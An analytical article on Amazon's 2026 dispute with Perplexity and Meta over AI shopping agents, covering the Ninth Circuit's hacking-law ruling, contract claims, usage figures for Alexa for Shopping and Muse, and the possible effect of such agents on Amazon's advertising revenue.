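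The judges began with the text of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. In federal law, "whoever" covers people and organisations. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person," the judges wrote, as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). Under the statute, then, only the customer or Perplexity could be the one accessing Amazon's computers.

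The panel concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. When a customer asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the customer's computer to Perplexity. Perplexity's servers then send back instructions on what to do next, according to an extract of the opinion in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Only the customer's browser exchanges data with Amazon. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had treated access as entry into a computer system or part of one, and the panel reasoned that Perplexity's servers made no such entry.

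Amazon had argued that Perplexity's instructions set the Assistant apart from an ordinary browser feature. A feature that fills in a saved address does not decide where to click, it said, whereas Perplexity's servers told the Assistant how to move through the store. The panel accepted this description but concluded that receiving screenshots and sending directions did not "by themselves" amount to entry.

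Two earlier cases concerned companies' access to Facebook. In *Power Ventures*, the company had directly caused messages to be sent on Facebook, and the court focused on authorization and assumed, without much analysis, that the company had gained access. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer, and the judge found that the extension's maker had not accessed Facebook. The Assistant does much more than that extension, but it also involves no direct contact between its maker's servers and the website. Ropes & Gray says the panel found this lack of contact decisive.

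The judges also considered the effect on customers. Under the rule of lenity, courts read unclear criminal laws in favour of the accused. The panel warned that, under Amazon's theory, someone who merely used an AI browser against a shop's wishes might be committing a crime. The California claim failed for much the same reason as the federal one, because the state law also applies to the person who accesses a computer or causes the access. Judge Milan Smith also wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

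Digital rights lawyers welcomed the result. EFF said it was right both legally and technically. McCarthy, who had called Chesney's decision "a shockingly poor effort", thought the appeals court had replaced a bad precedent with a better one, although it had not overturned *Power Ventures*.

Amazon asked the court to rehear the case, giving the example of a customer who says only "order paper towels", without naming a shop. Perplexity's software then chooses Amazon, presents the stored login and clicks through the secured pages. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon argues that the Assistant will enter the store under Perplexity's control whether or not the customer meant to go there. The example weakens the idea that the customer is simply using a tool to visit Amazon, since the customer may not know where the tool is going. But it does not change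 which computer connects to Amazon's, and the panel had relied on that fact. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place.

### Why Muse may be in a weaker position than Comet

Amazon blocked Muse ten days later. The Perplexity ruling may not cover Muse, because the case was decided on whose computer connects to Amazon's store. Perplexity's Comet runs on the customer's own computer, while Muse runs on a virtual machine on Meta's servers, so Meta's computer makes the connection when Muse opens a page in the store.

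The panel left room for a different result on such facts. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," it wrote, and it limited its decision to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon on the evidence before it. Ropes & Gray advises developers that agents that contact a website's servers directly may fare worse. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that agents that contact sites directly or act more autonomously could still expose their makers to liability. On this point, Amazon would probably have a stronger hacking claim against Meta than it had against Perplexity.

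Meta could argue that each customer has a separate virtual machine and the final say on every purchase, so the customer is visiting Amazon on a rented computer. On that view, Meta is no more an intruder than the maker of a browser. The panel's first step, that software is a tool and cannot itself gain access, would apply to Muse as well as to Comet.

Older cases could help either side. Eric Goldman, whose blog carries McCarthy's post, writes in the comments that he uses *Cablevision* to teach his internet law students about who, if anyone, infringes copyright when a person browses the web. In that case, about a video recorder that a company ran as a service, the court held that the customers who pressed the button made the recordings. By analogy, a Muse user who asks for paper towels might be the one who visits the shop. But in *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), the ticket seller won against a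 company whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, which he calls murky, RMG also relayed its customers' requests through its own network addresses to help them avoid blocks. A court that saw Muse as similar to RMG would be less likely to side with Meta.

The panel also did not decide whether the customer's permission was enough, the question Chesney had answered. A court would still have to decide that if it found that Meta accessed Amazon's computers. An article in Harvard's JOLT Digest argues that the law should presume authorization when an agent acts at a user's direction, but *Power Ventures* remains a serious obstacle to that view in the Ninth Circuit. Amazon would also have to prove its $5,000 loss, which the August decision did not address either, as ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes.

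### Contract claims and the amended complaint

The panel said in a footnote that its ruling did not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access "via private terms of service for its users". The popup that Muse users saw in September closely follows this approach. It cites the Conditions of Use, calls the agent unauthorized and reminds customers that they have agreed to them.

The footnote leaves a practical problem, because the people most clearly bound by those terms are Amazon's own customers. Goldman asks where the ruling leaves them if the agent's maker is not responsible. Amazon could in theory sue a customer for sending Muse to buy a stroller, but it seems very unlikely to want to. Closing the customer's account would be simpler, but Amazon would lose a customer. The popup is a milder use of the contract, citing it as a reason to turn the agent away.

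To hold the agent's maker liable, Amazon would need a further argument, such as that the maker itself accepted the Conditions of Use, perhaps by opening an account or using the store. Amazon could also bring tort claims, which cover civil wrongs outside contract. Ropes & Gray mentions unfair competition and trespass to chattels, which is interference with someone else's property, here a company's servers. The panel expressly left tort claims open. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, advise retailers to prohibit automated agents explicitly in their terms, make customers' consent conspicuous, and keep records of warnings, blocks and attempts to get round them. Amazon already has many of these records for Comet.

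A company can lose on hacking law and still win on contract, as the professional network LinkedIn did against hiQ Labs, a data company that copied its public profiles. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that copying public data was not unauthorized access under the CFAA. The lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. The outcome gives Amazon a reason to carry on, though the parallel is imperfect because hiQ was collecting data for its own business, while Comet and Muse shop for someone who has a valid account.

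Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse. According to Constantin, Amazon accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and the complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law. The disputed statement is presumably Perplexity's claim in its appeal brief that none of its computers ever had direct access to Amazon's. Perplexity also pointed out in the brief that Amazon's own expert had conceded there were "no direct requests from Perplexity hosts to Amazon.com".

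If Amazon can now prove otherwise, the August decision would lose its factual basis and the hacking claim could revive, though Amazon would have to explain why its expert said the opposite. So far only Amazon has made the accusation, and the case is back in the district court for further proceedings. The August decision addressed only Amazon's chances of winning on the evidence then available and did not settle the final result.

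A final victory for Perplexity would not necessarily open the store to Muse. In August the judges only lifted an order that would have kept Perplexity out, although MediaPost describes the decision as one that "allows Perplexity to shop on Amazon.com". They did not order Amazon to serve anyone's agent or to remove its technical barriers. To get Muse in, Meta would need to reach an agreement with Amazon or find another legal ground, such as competition law, to compel access.

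## What the usage figures for Alexa for Shopping and Muse show

With Muse shut out, Alexa for Shopping is the main AI assistant that customers can use in Amazon's store. On the October call, Jassy forecast that it would be the main agent there. He said that more than 400 million customers had used it in the past 12 months, that customer interactions had grown 570% in a year, and that US customers who used it spent 50% more per order than those who did not. Mark Zuckerberg had given figures for Muse a week earlier. Neither executive said how many orders the agents placed, which is the number that would help most in judging Jassy's claims.

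### From Rufus to the search bar

Alexa for Shopping grew out of Rufus, a chatbot that Amazon released as a trial in February 2024 and opened to all its US customers later that year. Amazon trained Rufus on its product catalogue, customer reviews, the questions and answers on product pages, and information from the wider web (Smith, 2025, *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant Rufus is so effective*). A shopper could ask how trail-running shoes differ from road-running shoes, or whether a coat was suitable for winter. Amazon later launched Rufus in the UK, India, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

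Customers had to click a blue and orange icon to open Rufus, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). On 13 May 2026 Amazon merged Rufus with Alexa+, the AI version of its voice assistant, to form Alexa for Shopping, which appears by default. The new assistant can recognise and answer questions typed into the app's main search bar. In an example from Amazon's launch post, someone types in the error code flashing on a dishwasher and gets advice on fixing the machine. Amazon also places AI-written overviews at the top of search results, even if customers haven't asked for them. Customers need neither a Prime membership nor an Amazon Echo device to use the assistant, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026).

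Many of Alexa for Shopping's features give advice. It compares products side by side, shows up to a year of price history, writes buying guides and finds items that resemble a photograph. It can also fill a cart from past orders or from a picture of a handwritten list. Its Scheduled Actions feature can add pet food to the cart every month, but the customer still has to check out.

Two features of Alexa for Shopping place orders for the customer. Auto-buy purchases a chosen product with the customer's default payment method when the price falls to a target the customer has set. Buy for Me makes purchases from other merchants' websites. These features make Alexa for Shopping a full shopping agent, but a customer can use it every day without letting it buy anything.

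The additions of 29 October mostly concern the customer's account. Amazon's feature list now includes more than 100 everyday actions, such as adding items to a baby registry, checking a gift card balance and finding out when an Audible subscription renews. They are available only to US customers (Walk-Morris, 2026, *Amazon adds over 100 Alexa for Shopping functions*). In November Amazon also began letting some US customers use the assistant by text message (James, 2026, *Amazon debuts text-to-shop AI agent feature*). Amazon announced all of this on or after the day it reported its results, so the additions can have contributed little to the growth in those results. They may well raise the next figures, because a customer who asks about a refund is interacting with the assistant without shopping.

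### What counts as a use

Amazon gave figures for the assistant at least four times in a year, and changed some of the measures along the way.

| Date | Customers | Interactions, compared with a year earlier | Buying | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 250 million "this year" | Up 210% | Rufus users 60% more likely to complete a purchase | Smith |
| May 2026 | More than 300 million in 2025 | Not given | Not given | Axios |
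| July 2026 | More than 350 million in 12 months | "Up five times" | US users spend 40% more per order | Retail Dive |
| October 2026 | More than 400 million in 12 months | Up 570% | US users spend 50% more per order | Constantin |

Jassy's 250 million in the first row covers roughly the first ten months of 2025, whereas the 400 million in the last row covers a full year. It is fairer to compare the 400 million with the 300 million customers who used Rufus in all of 2025, which gives an increase of about a third.

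Jassy's figure of 400 million covers 12 months of use, but Alexa for Shopping was less than six months old when he gave it, and Amazon had launched it only in the United States, which has about 340 million inhabitants. The total must therefore include people who used Rufus, presumably including some from before May and some in other countries. Amazon evidently regards Rufus and Alexa for Shopping as one product, since its feature list dates the launch of Alexa for Shopping to February 2024. That is a reasonable way to count, but far fewer than 400 million people may have tried the assistant in its present form.

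A 12-month total also counts someone who asked one question last November the same as someone who uses the assistant every day. Monthly users would be a better guide to habit. In 2025 Digital Commerce 360 reported Amazon's figure that monthly users had risen 140% in a year. PYMNTS's *Jassy Bets Big on AI Agents as AWS Surges 22%* attached the same 140% to the 250 million total, which seems to be a mix-up. In July 2026 Amazon's executives said that active users had nearly doubled, but without a starting number, that growth rate doesn't show how many there were.

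A single question in the search bar could probably make someone a user. Amazon's posts do not define a use, but they present the search bar as one of the places where customers talk to the assistant, and their examples include "Where is my order?" Counting everyone who scrolled past an AI overview would be harder to justify. Almost any customer who searched for a product would then be a user of the assistant, and the total would be a very poor measure of demand for it.

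Interactions are even harder to interpret, because a conversation with five questions might count as one interaction or five, and Amazon's choice of rule could change the total considerably. Growth of 570% means that the number reached 6.7 times its earlier level. If Amazon used the same rule in both years, people and the assistant did exchange many more messages.

### How much the default could explain

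The move to the search bar probably increased interactions more than the number of users. Rufus had already reached more than 300 million people in 2025, when they had to click its icon, so Amazon had most of its audience before the change. User growth did speed up afterwards. The 12-month total rose by about 50 million between the end of 2025 and the July call, and by another 50 million in the next three months. These totals are rounded, so the acceleration may be smaller than it looks.

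Interactions can rise without any change in what customers do. A customer might type ten questions a year into Amazon's search bar. Under Rufus, those questions went to the ordinary search engine unless the customer clicked the icon. Alexa for Shopping may answer all ten. A customer who never clicked the icon would then go from zero interactions to ten while typing the same words.

Rufus's growth before the change gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. In October 2025, without any help from the search bar, interactions were 3.1 times their level of a year earlier. If they had grown at the same rate for another year, they would have reached 3.1 times the October 2025 level. Instead they reached 6.7 times that level, a little more than twice as high. On that assumption, the new placement and Amazon's other changes that year roughly doubled use of the assistant. Products tend to grow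 more slowly as they age, so the changes may well have had a larger effect.

The July figures are consistent with this. Second-quarter interactions had risen about fivefold from a year before while active users had not quite doubled, so the average active user was interacting at least two and a half times as often. Some of the extra use could come from the search-bar feature, which Amazon introduced halfway through that quarter, and some from better answers, since people ask more follow-up questions when an assistant works well.

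Growth that comes from a default still matters, because customers benefit from a useful answer even if they weren't looking for an assistant. Amazon will also keep control of its own search bar, so the default is a good reason to believe Jassy's forecast. It is much weaker evidence that customers compared Amazon's assistant with the alternatives and preferred it.

The most relevant growth figure is for what Amazon calls agentic features, which carry out tasks. Schock (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping*, reports Amazon as saying that use of these features had grown more than eightfold since the start of the year. This figure is less reliable than the others because Schock used AI tools to produce the article. It also has no starting number, so eightfold growth could be from 100,000 users to 800,000 or from 10 million to 80 million, which would mean very different things for the future of shopping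 by agent.

### Why users might spend 50% more

Customers chose whether to use the assistant, so the spending figure does not prove that it makes people buy more. Users and non-users may have spent different amounts before the assistant existed. This would be a selection effect, a difference that comes from who joins each group rather than from what the group does.

To see how large such an effect can be, suppose that Amazon has only two kinds of customer, heavy buyers who spend $60 per order and light buyers who spend $30, and that everyone orders equally often. Suppose also that the assistant doesn't change what anyone spends, but heavy buyers are more likely to use it.

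| Group | Heavy buyers | Light buyers | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the assistant | 80% | 20% | (0.8 × $60) + (0.2 × $30) = $54 |
| Does not use it | 20% | 80% | (0.2 × $60) + (0.8 × $30) = $36 |

The users' average is 50% higher, which is the gap that Jassy reported, and the assistant has caused none of it.

This example assumes a very uneven split. If 60% of users and 40% of non-users were heavy buyers, the averages would be $48 and $42, a gap of only 14%. Selection could therefore account for the whole 50% only if the split were very uneven or the two kinds of buyer differed more in how much they spend. Nobody outside Amazon knows the real proportions.

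There are two reasons to expect a sizeable selection effect. People have more questions about a $400 vacuum cleaner than about toothpaste, so they will tend to use the assistant when an order is going to be large anyway. Also, a customer who has just ordered an expensive sofa may ask the assistant when the sofa will arrive, and would then count as a user with a large order even though the assistant had no part in the sale.

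Selection could also make the assistant's effect look smaller than it is. Frequent customers have more chances to come across the assistant, but they don't necessarily place big orders. Someone with free Prime delivery can order a single tube of toothpaste whenever it runs out. If the assistant's users include many such people, selection would lower their average order.

The gap also grew from 40% in July to 50% in October. This could happen simply because more people started using the assistant, even if the assistant itself did not improve. Suppose the example has 100 users and 100 non-users, and that 20 of the non-users, ten heavy buyers and ten light, begin to use the assistant. The users' average falls to $52.50, because the newcomers spend less on average than the existing users. The non-users' average falls further, to $33.75, because half of their heavy buyers have become users. The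 gap rises from 50% to 56%, although nobody is spending more. Amazon had just put the assistant in front of a great many people who had never clicked the old icon, so some movement of this kind is likely.

Other figures from Amazon have the same weakness. In 2025 Amazon said that customers who used Rufus during a shopping trip were at least 60% more likely to buy something, but people who ask about a product are presumably more serious about buying than people who are just browsing. In July 2026 Amazon said that shoppers who tried Alexa+ joined Prime at a rate nearly 25% higher, but people who like one Amazon service may be more inclined to try another.

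### The experiment that would settle it

Amazon could measure the assistant's effect by switching it off for a randomly chosen half of a group of customers and comparing what the two halves spend over several months. With enough customers, each half would have nearly the same mix of heavy and light buyers. The comparison would have to include everyone in each half, because counting only the customers who chose to use the assistant would reintroduce the selection effect.

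The right measure would be total spending per customer, after returns, because spending per order can mislead even in a well-designed experiment. If the assistant reminds a customer to add $30 of batteries to a $30 order of toys, and the customer would otherwise have bought the batteries the next day, the average order doubles to $60 while Amazon's sales stay the same. An assistant that can build a whole cart from a shopping list seems quite likely to combine orders this way.

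Amazon has published no such experiment with its figures. It had a good opportunity to run one in May, when it was introducing the assistant over about a week and showing AI overviews to millions of customers but not yet to everyone. A gradual launch works as an experiment if the company randomly selects who gets the product first. Online retailers routinely test changes to their sites this way, so Amazon may have a good estimate that it has chosen not to publish.

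### The $10 billion claimed for Rufus

Amazon came closest to claiming a causal effect in October 2025, when Jassy said that Rufus was on track to deliver more than $10 billion in "incremental annualized sales", meaning sales over a year that Amazon would not otherwise have made. The figure was a projection from the pace at that time.

According to Smith, Amazon calculates such numbers using a measure it calls "downstream impact", which tracks what customers buy after using a feature. It credits Rufus with purchases made within seven days, so it would count a shopper who asks about running shoes on Monday and buys a pair on Thursday. This sensibly allows for people who take a few days to decide, but it cannot by itself separate those whom Rufus persuaded from those who would have bought the shoes anyway. The word "incremental" implies that Amazon subtracts the second group, but the company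 has not explained how.

Extra sales of $10 billion a year come to $40 for each of 250 million users, or about one small order. That is believable, and it suggests that the assistant causes much less than the whole gap in spending. If it caused all of a 50% gap, a third of its users' spending would be extra, like $18 of the $54 in the example above. Extra sales of $10 billion would then imply total spending of $30 billion, or only $120 a year per user. Amazon's customers clearly spend far more than that, since Amazon (2026) reported North American sales of $112.9 billion for the third quarter alone.

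This check is rough because the $10 billion and the 50% come from different years, and the 50% covers only US customers. It also fails if the 50% applies only to orders on which customers consulted the assistant, since those could be a small part of what they buy. But if Jassy was comparing all orders by users with all orders by non-users, as his words suggest, Amazon's own estimate leaves much of the gap to be explained by selection.

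Amazon's profit from extra sales is also much smaller than the sales themselves. Smith cites a Business Insider report on internal plans from earlier in 2025, which projected that Rufus would indirectly add more than $700 million to operating profit that year and $1.2 billion by 2027. Both figures included money from ads in Rufus's answers. Herrera and Constantin report no updated estimate of added sales from the October 2026 call, although the assistant had gained many users by then.

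### Muse's first six weeks

Zuckerberg said in the week before Amazon's call that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse since its release in early September. Shopping was its most common use. More than a quarter of users had used it to shop, and the average purchase was above $200. Herrera, who reports these figures, adds that Muse had quickly replaced ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's App Store.

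Setting up Muse takes more intent than typing a question into a search bar people already use, so the 10 million figure is probably a better sign of curiosity about agents than as many Alexa for Shopping users would be. But it isn't a count of regular users, and millions of people may have tried a free, much-discussed app once and then forgotten it, as often happens with apps that top the charts.

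"Engaging in shopping" is also ambiguous, since it might include a person who asked Muse to compare two strollers and then bought one in a shop. Zuckerberg may have meant a quarter of the people still using Muse, which would be fewer people than a quarter of everyone who had set it up. Shopping was the most common use, but nearly three-quarters of users had apparently not tried it.

A few expensive orders could explain the surprisingly high average purchase. For example, nine purchases of $50 and one of $1,550 average $200, though most are $50. Muse also books travel, and a handful of flights would raise the average in the same way if Meta includes them. The median, the amount that half of all purchases exceed, would be more informative, but Zuckerberg did not give it.

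Selection also affects the $200 figure. An agent is most useful for purchases large enough to be worth comparing across shops, so people may use Muse for those and buy things like toothpaste themselves. Early users of a new AI product may also have more money than average. Amazon's block adds to the selection by keeping Muse out of the store where many Americans buy cheap everyday goods. The figure therefore doesn't show that Muse persuades anyone to spend more, and Zuckerberg did not claim that it did.

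### How large Muse's sales might be

Meta's numbers allow a rough estimate of scale. A quarter of 10 million users is 2.5 million shoppers. If each made one $200 purchase, they spent $500 million, or about 0.4% of Amazon's North American sales in the third quarter. The number of purchases is the weakest part of the estimate because Zuckerberg gave no figure for it.

| Assumption about the 2.5 million shoppers | Total spent through Muse | Share of Amazon's North American sales in the quarter |
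|---|---|---|
| One in ten makes one purchase | $50 million | 0.04% |
| Each makes one purchase | $500 million | 0.4% |
| Each makes three purchases | $1.5 billion | 1.3% |

The estimate treats Meta's "more than" figures as exact and assumes no returns. It also compares about six weeks of Muse with thirteen weeks of Amazon. If Muse's shoppers had kept up the middle row's pace for a full quarter, they would have spent a little over $1 billion, or just under 1% of Amazon's total.

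Amazon's sales figure has other problems as a basis for comparison. It includes advertising and membership fees, which are not purchases of goods. But for sales by independent merchants, it counts only Amazon's fees, while the Muse estimate counts the full price the customer paid. Because independent merchants sell so much on Amazon, the comparison probably makes Muse look larger relative to Amazon than it is.

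On any of these assumptions, purchases through Muse were tiny compared with Amazon's business, so Jassy's remark that few customers were doing much shopping this way is accurate for this one agent. They were also large for a product that had existed for six weeks. If the middle estimate is roughly right, many people were willing to let a new agent spend a substantial amount of money, which is some evidence against the idea that the experience was putting them off. Data on how satisfied they were with what they received, and whether they used Muse again, would be more useful than the total.

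### Why the two counts do not compare

Amazon's total of 400 million is 40 times Meta's 10 million, but the totals don't show how much more popular Amazon's assistant is. Amazon's covers a year, several countries and a product that began in 2024, while Meta's covers about six weeks, two countries and a product that began in September 2026. Amazon also placed its assistant inside a store that hundreds of millions of people already visited, whereas Meta had to persuade people to set up something new.

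The two companies also measure different behaviour. Amazon's total can include people who only asked about a parcel, and Meta's can include people who only set up Muse to sort email. Counting only Muse's shoppers would not make the totals comparable, because Amazon has not said what share of its 400 million users bought something through the assistant. The spending figures are not comparable either. Jassy gave the percentage difference in spending between two groups of customers but not how much either group spends, while Zuckerberg gave an amount with no comparison group.

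A fair comparison would compare how many orders each agent itself placed in the United States in the same month, and what share of those buyers bought through it again the next month. For Amazon, this would count orders placed by auto-buy and Buy for Me, but not answers in the search bar. Even those numbers could not show which agent Amazon's customers prefer while Muse is blocked.

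## What outside agents could cost Amazon in advertising

Amazon earns money from sales and from the ads people see while browsing its store. An agent like Muse does the browsing for them, which gives Amazon a reason to keep Muse out, however well the agent shops. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon's $78bn ad machine now sets the defaults agencies buy inside*, puts Amazon's advertising revenue at $78 billion a year, up from $2.95 billion in 2016.

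### What Amazon earns from a visit

When someone searches Amazon for running shoes, some of the results are sponsored listings, whose sellers have bid for a place in that search. A seller pays Amazon each time someone clicks on the listing, whether or not they buy. If they do buy, the seller also pays a commission, which is 15% in many categories.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 people click on an ad for shoes at $1 a click, and ten of them buy a pair for $50. The seller pays Amazon $100 for the clicks and $75 in commission, so Amazon earns $17.50 per pair, of which $10 is advertising. If the ten buyers had instead sent agents that found the same shoes without clicking on an ad, Amazon would still collect the $75 but lose the $100. The average loss per order would be smaller across the whole store, because many purchases don't begin with a paid click.

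A visit also lets Amazon see what a person searched for, opened and passed over. It can use this to choose recommendations and target ads, including ads outside the store. Amazon may also sell the person something else during the visit, such as a rain cover to someone who came for a stroller.

| Source of income | When an outside agent shops | How Amazon might keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, or the margin on Amazon's own goods | Continues | No change needed |
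| Sponsored listings | Lost if no person sees or clicks on them | A fee per order, or paid placement in the results that agents receive |
| Browsing data | Amazon sees the order and the agent's page visits, but not the customer's request | An agreement that the agent's maker shares the request |
| Extra purchases | Mostly lost | Suggestions that the agent passes on |
| Ads on Prime Video and other sites | Continue, but with poorer data for aiming them | Data from other visits |

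Amazon does not break down its advertising revenue by type of ad. *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, from the seller trade site EcomCrew, says most of the advertising runs on Amazon's own platforms, such as its search results and product pages. If that is right, most of the revenue comes from places that agents could affect.

Amazon doesn't publish its profit from advertising either, but its results suggest that the store depends heavily on it. Amazon reported a combined third-quarter operating profit of $10.3 billion for its North American and international segments, which include both the store and the ads. Advertising revenue that quarter was $19.64 billion. If a little over half of that was profit, advertising accounted for all of the two segments' operating profit, and everything else in them together broke even. The segments also carry the costs of newer ventures, so the store itself probably did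 better than break even. Jassy told analysts that the retail business had a double-digit operating margin, but 鲍 notes that his figure included advertising.

### What could survive

An agent that uses the ordinary web page may also click on sponsored listings, and the seller might pay for a click that no person made. Whether that hurts the seller depends on what the agent does next. Amazon (2026) argued in August that advertisers "adjust bids based on real-world performance". It was responding to a US Federal Trade Commission lawsuit that accused it of misleading advertisers about its ad prices and auctions. Amazon also said that its conversion rate (the share of ad clicks that end in a purchase) rose 24% between 2021 and 2025.

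Amazon wrote this in its own defence, but the point about bids is sensible and applies equally to agents. If an agent opens 30 listings to compare them and buys one product, clicks become less valuable and sellers will bid less. If it clicks only when it is about to buy, each click is worth more, and higher bids could make up for some of the lost clicks.

Amazon could instead charge a fee for each order an agent places. In the shoe example, the fee would have to be $10, a fifth of the price, for Amazon to be no worse off. Meta probably wouldn't want to pay that, because it hopes to earn money from commerce itself and may expect Amazon to pay it for sending the customer. Sellers might pay, since they would be spending less on clicks. Jassy presumably had this kind of bargain in mind when he said the two sides would have to make "the right exchange of value".

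Paid placement for agents is harder to design. Amazon could send the agent a product list in which some sellers had paid for a high position. A seller will pay only if the position makes a sale more likely, but an agent that favours products because someone paid for them is working against its user. If the agent ignores the payments, sellers might do better to spend the money on lower prices, which any competent agent would take into account. Shoppers would then pay less, and Amazon would lose most of the advertising income.

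Amazon can most easily keep the ads inside Alexa for Shopping, because it controls the assistant and a person still reads the answers. Amazon already sells ads in conversational shopping, and PPC Land (2026) reported that the first conversion figures for them came out with the second-quarter results. An answer has room for fewer products than a page of search results, but an advertiser learns more from a question about shoes for flat feet and muddy trails than from a search for "running shoes".

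Amazon therefore has a financial reason to want customers to use its own assistant, whichever agent is better for them. But its assistant could also reduce its advertising revenue. When auto-buy orders a product because the price has fallen to the customer's target, nobody sees a sponsored listing. As Amazon automates more purchases, it will increasingly face the same problem that Muse creates.

### The third-quarter result

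Amazon's advertising brought in $19.64 billion between July and September 2026, 11% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Without the effect of exchange rates, growth was 12%. Analysts had expected about 18%, according to 许's *华尔街看到了AWS的野心，却看不清亚马逊广告业务的未来* for Wallstreetcn. Growth had been 22% in each of the four quarters to March 2026 and 26% in the next quarter, according to Rijo's *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11% after Prime Day moves* (2026).

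Jassy said on the October call that outside agents did not cause the slowdown in advertising growth. Amazon attributed it to "timing anomalies primarily related to Prime Day (and a couple other timing factors)", and Jassy expected growth to return to the high teens in the holiday quarter.

Muse cannot have been the main cause of the shortfall. Between its release and the block, it could shop on Amazon for at most about 12 of the quarter's 92 days, and only for users in the United States. Amazon's advertising revenue grew 12% instead of the 18% analysts expected, a difference of roughly $1.1 billion. To cause that in 12 days, Muse would have had to eliminate about 40% of all Amazon's advertising revenue on those days, including revenue from ads on Prime Video.

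Muse's sales were probably far too small for that. By the earlier middle estimate, Muse's users had spent $500 million at all shops by late October. Even if they had spent all of it at Amazon before the block, and Amazon had lost advertising worth a fifth of every order, the loss would have been only $100 million, about a tenth of the shortfall.

Other AI products had more time to affect the quarter's results. No court order kept Perplexity's Comet off Amazon at any point in those three months. Chatbots can also reduce Amazon's ad revenue without placing an order. Someone who asks ChatGPT for the best running shoes and then looks up the recommended pair on Amazon is less likely to click on a rival's sponsored listing. Amazon can see some of this in its traffic, so Jassy presumably had a basis for his statement, but the quarterly results don't separate these shoppers from others.

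### How much Prime Day explains

In 2025 Prime Day fell entirely in the third quarter. In 2026 Amazon held it in the second quarter in most large countries, and says the move took about four percentage points off third-quarter growth in total sales. Adding four points to advertising's 12% growth gives 16%, well short of 22%.

But the move could have hurt advertising more than total sales. Total sales include Amazon's cloud business, which doesn't take part in Prime Day, and sellers have good reason to spend heavily on ads when many shoppers are ready to buy. 鲍 reports that Prime Day and other short-term factors took about 8.5 percentage points off advertising growth. Without them, growth would have been 20.5%, close to its earlier pace.

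That estimate, about $1.5 billion of advertising, is large but believable. EMARKETER's *Amazon builds a stronger retail ecosystem with AI, ads, and grocery* puts sales during the 2026 event at $15.68 billion, up 7.1%, which implies about $14.6 billion for 2025. For the estimate to be right, sellers would have had to spend roughly a tenth of that 2025 figure on extra advertising.

Adding second- and third-quarter revenue together provides a check that does not rely on Amazon's explanation. Prime Day fell in one of those quarters in both years, so the total is mostly unaffected by the change in its timing. The revenue figures here come from Rijo.

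| Advertising revenue | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | $15.69 billion | $19.81 billion | 26% |
| Third quarter | $17.70 billion | $19.64 billion | 11% |
| Both quarters | $33.39 billion | $39.45 billion | 18% |

Excluding currency effects, growth over the six months was nearly 19%. Moving Prime Day therefore seems to explain about two-thirds of the fall from 22% to 12%, leaving three or four percentage points unexplained. The other timing factors may account for the rest, for example if some revenue moved into the fourth quarter. Advertising growth may also be slowing as the business gets larger. Amazon's forecast of growth in the high teens fits that explanation, since growth was 22% in the same quarter of 2025.

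The change in Prime Day's timing should not have surprised analysts either. Amazon warned in July that the change would cut total third-quarter sales growth by four percentage points, EMARKETER reports, so analysts' forecasts of about 18% advertising growth presumably allowed for it. They may have underestimated how much sellers spend on ads around the event, or demand for ads may have been weaker than they expected, for reasons that aren't clear from the published figures.

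So Jassy's statement is almost certainly true of Muse and probably true of outside agents in general. His broader suggestion that the slowdown was due to timing is mostly right, but Amazon's advertising growth would probably have slowed a little by then even without the move.

### Why a clean quarter says little about later years

Amazon's advertising results are a poor test of the threat from outside agents while it blocks Muse from its store. However good Muse becomes, it cannot make purchases there that bypass the ads, so the next few quarters' results may show no effect. Even if agents had access, they would probably reduce ad revenue gradually, because sellers would lower their bids only after noticing fewer clicks or fewer sales per click.

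Blocking agents could also cost Amazon sales. A customer who wants Muse to do the shopping may let it buy from Walmart, and Amazon then loses both the commission and the advertising revenue. In the shoe example, Amazon receives $7.50 from an order through an agent, $17.50 from an order by a person and nothing from an order at Walmart. Blocking the agent makes Amazon more money if more than about 43% of the customers who would have used it buy the shoes from Amazon themselves.

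That percentage depends on the invented prices and leaves out the value of the data and of future orders, but it helps explain Jassy's position. In 2026, most Amazon customers whose agent is blocked will probably order by hand, because agents are new and shopping at Amazon is a habit. If people come to rely on agents, fewer will do this, and eventually Amazon would earn more by allowing the agents. Amazon can therefore sensibly block Muse now and still expect to work with outside agents later.

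### Who owns the customer relationship

Two days after the block, Bishop (2026) asked in *Amazon’s fight with Meta* which company would hold the relationship with the customer once agents place the orders, and how money will change hands. If Muse could order from Amazon, each company would have part of that relationship. Amazon would still have the customer's account, deliver the parcel and handle any return. Meta would have the first conversation, in which the person says what they want and what they are willing to spend.

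That conversation is valuable because it happens before the shopper chooses a shop. Sellers pay for sponsored listings on Amazon largely because so many shoppers begin there. If those shoppers began with Muse instead, Amazon would become one of several shops Muse could choose from, and might have to pay Meta for a good position, as its own sellers now pay Amazon. Muse carries no advertising so far, but Amazon has to consider that Meta might introduce it once millions of people shop through Muse.

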